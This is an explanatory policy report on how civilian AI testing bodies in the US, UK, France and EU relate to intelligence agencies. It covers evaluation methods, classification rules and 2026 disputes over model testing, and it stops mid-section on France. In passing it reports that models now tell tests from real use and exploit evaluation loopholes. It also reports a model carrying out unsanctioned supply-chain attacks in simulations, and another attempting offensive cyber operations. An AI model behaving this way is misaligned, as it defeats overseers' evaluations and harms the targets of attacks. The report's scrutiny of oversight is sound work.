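# How civilian AI oversight bodies should relate to national security and intelligence agencies

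## What is a civilian AI oversight body, and what could intelligence agencies do for it?

A civilian AI oversight body is a public body, outside the military and the intelligence services, that tests, advises on or regulates the most capable AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science ministry with more than 100 technical staff. The United States has CAISI (officially CAISSI since 2026), a much smaller testing centre in the Commerce Department, and the European Union has its AI Office. Part of their job is judging whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a power company's computers. But much of what governments know about weapons, hacking and foreign adversaries is held by the security agencies: intelligence agencies, which gather and analyse secret information, and related bodies in the military and government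 cyber defence. How close a civilian body should be to these agencies is an open question, and governments have given quite different answers.

### Models, tests and powers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a model. Guidance from the US intelligence community, quoted in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), similarly covers "any general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a narrower term, "covered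 frontier model", for a model that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds to have passed a classified threshold of hacking ability.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. AISI (2024), then called the AI Safety Institute, described four techniques. Automated question sets are the cheapest and give a broad but shallow picture. In red-teaming, experts probe the model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what people can do with the model's help to what similar people can do with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations test how far the model gets on a long task when it is given tools. Some results are simple percentages. For example, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Other results describe how a model behaves. In September 2026,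 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or suppliers that a target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Neither kind of score is enough to establish how much danger there is. A high score in microbiology doesn't show whether any group wants to make a pathogen, or which step is holding it back. Those questions call for a threat assessment, which is an intelligence agency's judgement of who might do harm, how, and how likely that is. The scores have also become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

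Civilian bodies differ greatly in what they can do about a worrying result. AISI is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model, and does not certify any model as "safe". CAISI is in the same position, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. By contrast, the European Commission explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to request information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Access can extend to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out, and a company that refuses faces a fine. The Commission still tries technical talks with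 companies first.

This difference affects how each kind of body can deal with security agencies. A body that only tests depends on companies choosing to grant it access and on others trusting its results, so it could lose both if it gets a reputation for taking sides. A body that can forbid things has legal power to rely on, but it has to give reasons for its orders, which is awkward when those reasons are secret.

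### The agencies and their secrets

Intelligence agencies do several kinds of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts 18 members of the US intelligence community, nine of them in the Defense Department. The NSA does signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and breaking codes. It also protects sensitive government information and runs operations on computer networks, so it both defends against hacking and uses it. GCHQ is its British counterpart. The CIA collects human intelligence, meaning information from people, and carries out covert action. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign armed forces.

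Two kinds of institution outside the spy agencies also matter for AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these reasons, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes them as possible sites for classified evaluations. A civilian body would want different things from different institutions. For example, a weapons scientist can tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct, while an analyst of foreign groups may know whether anyone is trying to build one.

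Most of what these institutions know is classified, so classification rules determine what a civilian body could do with it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes the American rules. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". To read it, a person must pass a background check and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Even someone with the highest clearance must also have a "need to know", which means that their official work requires that particular information.

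Two further rules limit what an oversight body can publish. Anyone who paraphrases classified information in a new document must classify that document at the same level, so one secret paragraph can keep the body from publishing the part of a test report that relies on it. The agency that originally classified the information also keeps control of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Security* page shows how this affects an existing civilian regulator. The commission has cleared staff and holds classified material, but it cannot declassify another agency's information without that agency's permission. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and someone who lawfully holds a document can challenge its classification. Even so, a security clearance does not give its holder permission to disclose classified information.

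### Four roles

A security agency can be a civilian body's source of information, a fellow tester, a user of the same models, or a rival for authority, and the NSA is all four to CAISI.

CAISI, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, belongs to a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Through the taskforce, officials who know about weapons or hacking can tell CAISI's testers what to look for, though it is hard to judge from outside how much secret material is shared.

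The agencies also test AI models. In May 2026, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. The NSA's AI Security Center also works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon.

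Intelligence agencies are also customers for AI models, and they can want a model because of an ability that a civilian tester would record as a danger. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The same article relays New York Times reporting on the NSA's experiments with Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The agency was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

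Rivalry between civilian and intelligence agencies over AI evaluation became public in spring 2026. The White House had proposed putting an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Commerce officials were resisting, according to Washington Post reporting that Defense One (2026) summarised in May. Under the White House order that followed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered". Commerce, acting through NIST, is only consulted on the scheme's design and is not named among those the director must consult on the decision itself. OpenAI was among the companies arguing that a civilian agency should do the evaluating.

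### From separation to control

These roles can combine in many ways, but the possible relationships fall roughly along a line. At one end is separation, in which the civilian body has no channel to the agencies and works from open science and hired expertise. It can still do a good deal. For one of AISI's first studies of hacking, security specialists at the private firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into discrete tasks and compared language models' performance on each with that of experts. Some of a civilian body's work needs no secrets, and a spy agency could probably add little to it. For example, AISI once had a model give career advice to invented teenagers. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, but 13% of the time when the parents were less well off.

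The next step is consultation, in which the body sends an agency questions or a draft and gets back an opinion. The agency keeps the evidence behind its opinion, so the body has to take the opinion largely on trust. With a cleared team, some of the body's staff read the secret material and form their own view, while their colleagues keep working in the open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cleared employees are an imperfect model for this, because the commission's subject was secret from the start. In joint testing, agency and civilian staff examine the same model together, as CAISI's agreements allow. The civilian staff then see the agency's methods as well as its conclusions, and the agency sees the civilian staff's methods and early results.

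At the far end, an intelligence agency sets the test and decides who has passed. Executive Order 14409 comes close to this for one purpose. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and make the final determination. The objection is fair, but the NSA controls only a label and whatever follows from it. The Treasury and CISA share the work of building the benchmark, developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

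A country can be at several points on the line at once. The United States has both joint testing at CAISI and NSA control over the "covered" designation. A single body might also sensibly work with an agency on hacking while keeping the agency well away from research on bias.

### Security capture

Closer arrangements raise the fear of security capture, a lasting shift of a civilian body's priorities or findings towards what security agencies want and away from its public mandate. The term is modelled on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A line of research that stopped without explanation, or conclusions that softened after an agency had read the draft, would suggest security capture. One joint project, one report that an agency happens to like, or a recruit from the agencies does not amount to it. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used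 to be GCHQ's chief AI officer, and his knowledge of GCHQ is useful to a body that deals with it.

Elected leaders may also change the body's mandate to put security first. This differs from capture, even where the effect on the body's work looks the same. For example, NIST announced that CAISI and companies had renegotiated their older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. People who dislike that choice know who made it and can argue with it, and a later secretary can undo it. In a case of capture, the body's practice drifts while its written mandate stays the same, and no one has to answer for the change.

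Real cases are harder to classify. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in the story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), worried that somebody might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being nearer the president might bring the centre prominence and money. The arrangement is neither security capture, since the feared beneficiary is industry, nor an open decision about the mandate. Outsiders cannot compare CAISI's findings from before and after the request, because the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June, as Transformer reported.

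Keeping away from the agencies avoids this danger, but it also limits what a civilian body can learn. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said, citing the head of the NSA, that Mythos had needed only hours to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems. The claim is second-hand, and SecurityWeek reported that the agency declined to comment. If it is even roughly right, it is among the most important things anyone had learned about the model. A civilian body that kept its distance would have heard it from a senator, without details of the method, the conditions or the failures. Those details could have been available to a body with cleared staff present, but it would have needed the agencies' permission to publish them and their goodwill to be invited back.

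## Who tests frontier models for the US government?

The work is split among several agencies. As of December 2026, CAISI runs the unclassified tests from inside the Commerce Department, under voluntary agreements with AI companies. The NSA director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered". Another part of Commerce controls exports, and in June it used that power to force two Anthropic models out of circulation. White House officials have been moving to supervise some of CAISI's senior staff themselves. Nobody planned this arrangement as a whole. Most of it came out of a few months of 2026 when Commerce, the Treasury and several White House offices disagreed about who should be in charge.

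### A small institute in Commerce

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It placed the institute in NIST. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* lists an initial budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 members, including the large AI companies. The budget figure is second-hand and covers only the start, but it is consistent with an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, that still called the body "tiny" in November 2026.

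The institute had little money and no legal powers, so it had to work by agreement with AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. The institute and its British counterpart jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Later in 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS taskforce, keeping the civilian body as chair. According to NIST, CAISI convenes the taskforce, and members regularly comment on CAISI's evaluations. An intelligence agency that wanted a say in how the government tested commercial models could have one through the Commerce Department.

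In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new version "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The centre continued to test models, so The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* is only partly right to describe the change as a turn away from safety evaluation and towards standards and coordination with industry. The centre's current mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may endanger national security, such as those involving hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for backdoors in them (hidden ways into a system), and defends American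 technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The mandate does not list bias or other social harms.

The mandate gives the centre "unclassified" evaluations but gives nobody the lead on classified ones, though it has the centre coordinate with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence community on methods and tests. This gap probably didn't matter much while models were poor at hacking, but it did by the spring of 2026.

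The administration had also been giving CAISI more to do. In its AI Action Plan, it told the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, pointed out in a letter to Lutnick. According to NIST, CAISI began to help evaluate AI systems before agencies buy them, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government.

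### Spring 2026: new agreements and a rival proposal

CAISI's leadership was unsettled that spring. In April, Commerce picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, then dropped him almost immediately. Khanna says this happened four days into his tenure, while Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, says he was still being onboarded. Anthropic was at odds with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Khanna writes that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic cost Burns the job, but that is not proof. Chris Fall took over. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*.

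On May 5 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI therefore had arrangements with five of the leading developers, and the provision for classified testing took it into an area that its mandate had left open.

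Three days later CAISI took the announcement down. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the reason was "sensitivity" at the White House. The link first led to an error message and later redirected to CAISI's website, The Next Web found, and neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The agreements themselves seem to still be in place.

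The rival plan came from National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity. He wanted to put a testing centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The Post's sources called the conflict between Commerce and the national security aides a "knife fight". Policy was changing almost daily. In one week in May, Politico reported that the administration might vet new models before release, and the administration then backed away from the idea. That same week, a lobbyist complained that "there is no clarity" because White House factions wanted different things.

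The intelligence community knows a great deal about hacking, while CAISI had a head start in building tests and hiring staff to run them. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should contribute wherever they had special expertise but should not run all the testing, since the government's expertise in biological and chemical weapons lies outside the NSA.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On June 2, Trump signed the order that settled part of this dispute. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump rejected that draft in May because he worried it would stifle innovation. Media reports credit David Sacks, his former AI adviser, with persuading him to wait, and Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days. The final text mentions neither CAISI nor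 the intelligence centre that Cairncross had proposed.

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary scheme for companies to submit their models. The White House text distributes the roles like this:

| Official | Building the test and the scheme | The "covered" determination |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury secretary | Leads | No stated role |
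| NSA director, for the Defense Department | Leads | Decides |
| CISA director, for Homeland Security | Leads | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST director, for Commerce | Consulted | No stated role |

Commerce thus went from convening the other agencies to advising them. The Treasury's leading role is more surprising. The Brennan Center accepts that the department understands threats to banks, but doubts that it has the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risk. CISA's work is more relevant, but the administration had cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed taking another $700 million from its budget. The NSA had lost leaders to a political purge in 2025 but had otherwise escaped steep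 cuts. It may therefore have more influence in the partnership than its formal share of the leadership suggests.

The test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Section 3 sets up no equivalent test for biology or chemistry, though CAISI's mandate still includes both.

The sentence that empowers the NSA director is loosely drafted. The three departments are to build the benchmark and "determine the threshold" for a covered model, and then comes the line "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read strictly, the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists takes the clause to cover the verdict on each model as well, which fits the rest of the section, because developers can ask the government whether a particular model qualifies.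 In a letter that his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took the director's role to include deciding when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order requires the agencies to share them "as appropriate" but doesn't make clear who judges that.

The voluntary scheme has three parts. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that hospitals, banks and other operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

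In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. Press reports often describe them as a period before public release, which may be much later. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. If the scheme had existed then and Anthropic had joined it, the government would have had the model for up to a month before any of those organisations received it.

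The bar on mandatory licensing at the end of section 3 only stops officials from claiming that section 3 itself gives them that power. A later clause preserves whatever authority other laws already give government departments. Within two weeks of the signing, Commerce had turned to one of those laws.

### The halt on publication

By then CAISI had largely stopped publishing. The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to continue testing and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that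 the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing.

The scope of the halt is harder to establish. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of the centre's publications has several items from after June. They include assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint assessment with Britain's AISI of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, so CAISI was still reporting on models more than two months after the instruction. None of the later items is an assessment of an American model. The halt seems to have affected mainly American models, the ones CAISI sees before the public does.

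The reports on Chinese models have changed too. Khanna complained in August that the latest ones no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to study both and to publish "as appropriate". CAISI and AISI did publish findings about hacking, reporting that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations during their tests. Fear of drawing attention to dangerous abilities therefore cannot fully explain the halt, unless the administration thinks the danger is smaller when the model is Chinese. The difference may be that anybody can download these Chinese models and test them, so a government report reveals less.

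Objections came from both parties. On June 30, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help researchers and companies outside government. He also called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

### Export controls for Anthropic, a request to OpenAI

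On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had been out for less than a week. The bureau relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology. American export rules can treat giving such technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic took both models down for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality.

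A tip from another company apparently set this off. According to the Brennan Center, the company had warned that foreign adversaries might use a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as its point of contact. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. Fall and Cairncross each held technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross's existing clash with Bessent got worse, as he thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought he lacked urgency. Neither account mentions the NSA or any other intelligence agency, though secret advice would be unlikely to appear in the press.

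CAISI helped get the models back. Anthropic said, in a statement Mitchell quotes, that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The statement may well be accurate, but the public heard a government laboratory's verdict from the company whose product it was testing, while the laboratory was under instructions not to publish its own reports.

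Mythos 5 returned first, for limited use, after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Mitchell says Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks, while NDTV says nearly three. The staged return could explain the difference.

The White House put softer pressure on OpenAI, asking it to delay the broad release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI moved to a staged release, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The article mentions no legal order and names no agency that had examined the model. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen Commerce stop a competitor's product. Earlier in the year, it had also seen the Pentagon label the same competitor a supply chain risk, which a federal judge later found to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Investors and executives told Axios that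 they wanted fixed rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access.

The government's strongest known action against a frontier model in 2026 therefore came from a civilian department, which used a national security power after a company complained. The classified benchmark was very unlikely to exist only ten days after the order. There is also no public sign that a CAISI evaluation prompted the decision, although CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic and might have been the obvious body to consult.

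### The August framework and CAISI's new director

The 60 days in section 3 ran out on August 1. The voluntary framework dates from that month, but the government has not published it, and the order did not require it to. Outsiders therefore have to work mostly from the text of section 3. In June, the Brennan Center asked what would happen if the 30 days ended before the testers had finished, or if the testers and the developer disagreed about how to fix a flaw. The order covers neither case. Read literally, it allows the developer to release the model, but after the June interventions it would be risky for a company to rely on that.

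CAISI was missing from other parts of the new system as well. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. This may not have been a new decision to exclude CAISI, since Section 2 of the order had already assigned such a clearinghouse to the Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, without mentioning Commerce.

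On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary and expected to announce a successor within weeks. Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House had pushed Fall out. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and NIST's director since June 30, took over as acting head. He was still doing both jobs in September, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent leader.

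The double appointment may have helped CAISI. Section 3 has Commerce give its advice through the NIST director, so the lead agencies had to consult the person who now also headed CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether this gave CAISI any influence over the August framework.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House

On September 29, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI was accordingly renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. At about the same time, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police their own AI development.

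Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its stated mandate is quite different from the May proposal to have the intelligence community test models, although Clayton's appointment made it look like a return to that plan. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The announcement, as reported, contains nothing about testing models, setting thresholds or delaying releases.

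Most of the other known members also come from outside intelligence. They include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Neither the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 nor CAISI's mandate depends on the Force, but its coordinator, whose main job is running the intelligence community, has direct access to the president and could come to influence both.

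On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, including a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. If the claim is right, Commerce began to share control of the centre in about April, before the agreements, the order or the halt, and Cairncross was helping to manage CAISI at around the time he proposed a rival to it.

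Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross heads an intelligence agency, so the transfer would bring CAISI closer to the president's staff than to the NSA. In November, former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting that fits the plan but does not confirm that the three transfers had gone through.

The centre's technical work continues under its new name. It has issued guidance on preparing for incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate models, and it is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to uplift studies. Officially, it still leads the government's unclassified evaluations.

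## How do Britain, France and the European Union divide the work?

American officials spent much of 2026 fighting over who should test frontier models. Britain, France and the European Union had already settled the question in different ways. Britain keeps its testers in a civilian institute that draws on the security agencies' knowledge and sometimes borrows their staff. In France, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps to run AI evaluation. The EU's AI Office has legal powers that neither national body has, but the EU has no intelligence agency of its own to tell the office what to look for.

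| | Britain: AISI | France: INESIA | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Cabinet Office since July 2026, science department before | Defence and security secretariat, jointly with the economy ministry | European Commission |
| Powers over developers | None | None of its own | Can demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines |
| Classified information | Through partner agencies; extent not public | Through the secretariat; extent not public | No right to member states' intelligence |
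| Staff from security agencies | Director from GCHQ in 2025–26; some policy staff | The national cyber-defence agency is a member | No known standing arrangement |
| Budget | £66 million a year | Relies on its members' resources | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Publications | Research, some model evaluations, testing software | Mainly methods and joint exercises | Guidance and codes; much company material stays confidential |

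### AISI's new name, directors and department

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with those two subjects through other programmes.

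Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They were mostly right, since weapons and hacking were among AISI's first subjects, but its early study of career advice to teenagers would fit awkwardly into the new remit. *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) records that Kyle set out the change to both Houses, so this was an open political decision about the mandate, not a case of security capture.

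The announcement also named the agencies AISI would work with. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, helps it assess "dual-use" scientific abilities, which have both peaceful and military uses. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contributes expertise on hacking. A new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer lets people download them.

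In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became interim director of AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that this would probably strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Those agencies use AI as well as study its dangers, and Beaumont's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, credits him with speeding up "responsible AI adoption" among them.

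Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, has since returned there after about a year as AISI's director. In August 2026, the government made Henry de Zoete director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Burnikell came from the civil service. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute, so AISI no longer has a director from the intelligence world.

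AISI also moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up its former parent, the science department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use AI, so AISI's testers now share a department with the officials responsible for promoting AI inside government. That could create a conflict of interest even without an intelligence agency's involvement, although the science department had much the same mix of duties.

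The move also put AISI close to the prime minister. On 30 November Burnham asked it to publish a letter warning him about growing risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The letter cited "significant limitations" in current safety methods and a lack of reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The warning suited Burnham, who was then campaigning for an international agreement on AI, but a prime minister who found such a letter inconvenient might have kept it private.

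AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, differ more clearly in funding. As of mid-2026, AISI had a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. CAISI started with far less. The British government's November budget added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement does not specify AISI's share.

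AISI also publishes a good deal, including a report on trends in frontier AI, a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and Inspect, a free set of tools for running evaluations. It is unclear how much secret material its staff see. Its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the national security community, but former security officials do not automatically keep access to their old employers' files.

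### Why Britain's public cyber defenders are inside GCHQ

The NCSC, AISI's main partner on hacking, is a public advice service inside GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and its chief executive answers to GCHQ's director. It gives guidance to small businesses and helps organisations recover from attacks.

Britain opened the centre in October 2016 to replace a confusing set of older bodies. A company that had just lost its customer records could easily have been unsure which one to call. GCHQ's information security arm gave technical advice, and CERT-UK, in the Cabinet Office, responded to incidents. Another unit assessed cyber threats, and a centre accountable to MI5 advised infrastructure operators.

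The chancellor, George Osborne, announced the merger in a speech at GCHQ in November 2015. The main argument for putting the new centre in GCHQ was that it already employed many of the government's best specialists, and that its interception of foreign communications was a major source of information about what hostile states were doing. A separate civilian agency would have had to compete with GCHQ for staff and ask it for intelligence.

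The arrangement put the advice in one place and let the centre use secret intelligence when it warned the public. In February 2018, for example, the British government blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack that had begun in Ukraine the previous year. The government relied on an NCSC assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Private researchers could study the malicious software but had no access to GCHQ's intercepts.

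The main drawback was a loss of trust and openness. A company that reports a weakness to the NCSC has to believe that GCHQ's own hackers won't exploit it. The public also has less right to see the NCSC's papers than it had to see CERT-UK's, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the department CERT-UK belonged to but not GCHQ or the NCSC. The Act still covers AISI, which is part of the Cabinet Office, but section 23 exempts any information that GCHQ has supplied, directly or indirectly. A member of the public could therefore request an AISI test report and receive it without the NCSC advice that had shaped it.

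Britain did not repeat the 2016 choice when it set up AISI, probably for good practical reasons. AISI needed researchers from AI companies and universities, many of whom would want to publish or were not British citizens. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting top technical talent to government despite paying less than the private sector. GCHQ would have found it harder to attract these researchers because it generally recruits British citizens for secret work.

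AISI and the NCSC have since worked more closely on one subject, incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October 2026 the government said that the two bodies were working out how to respond to such incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that one could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The case for cooperation here is strong because AISI knows how the agents behave, the NCSC knows how to contain an intrusion, and neither could quickly do the other's job.

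### France puts a security secretariat in joint charge

France did nearly the opposite. Its cyber-defence agency, ANSSI, has been separate from the intelligence services since the government created it in 2009. But the country's AI evaluators work under a security body.

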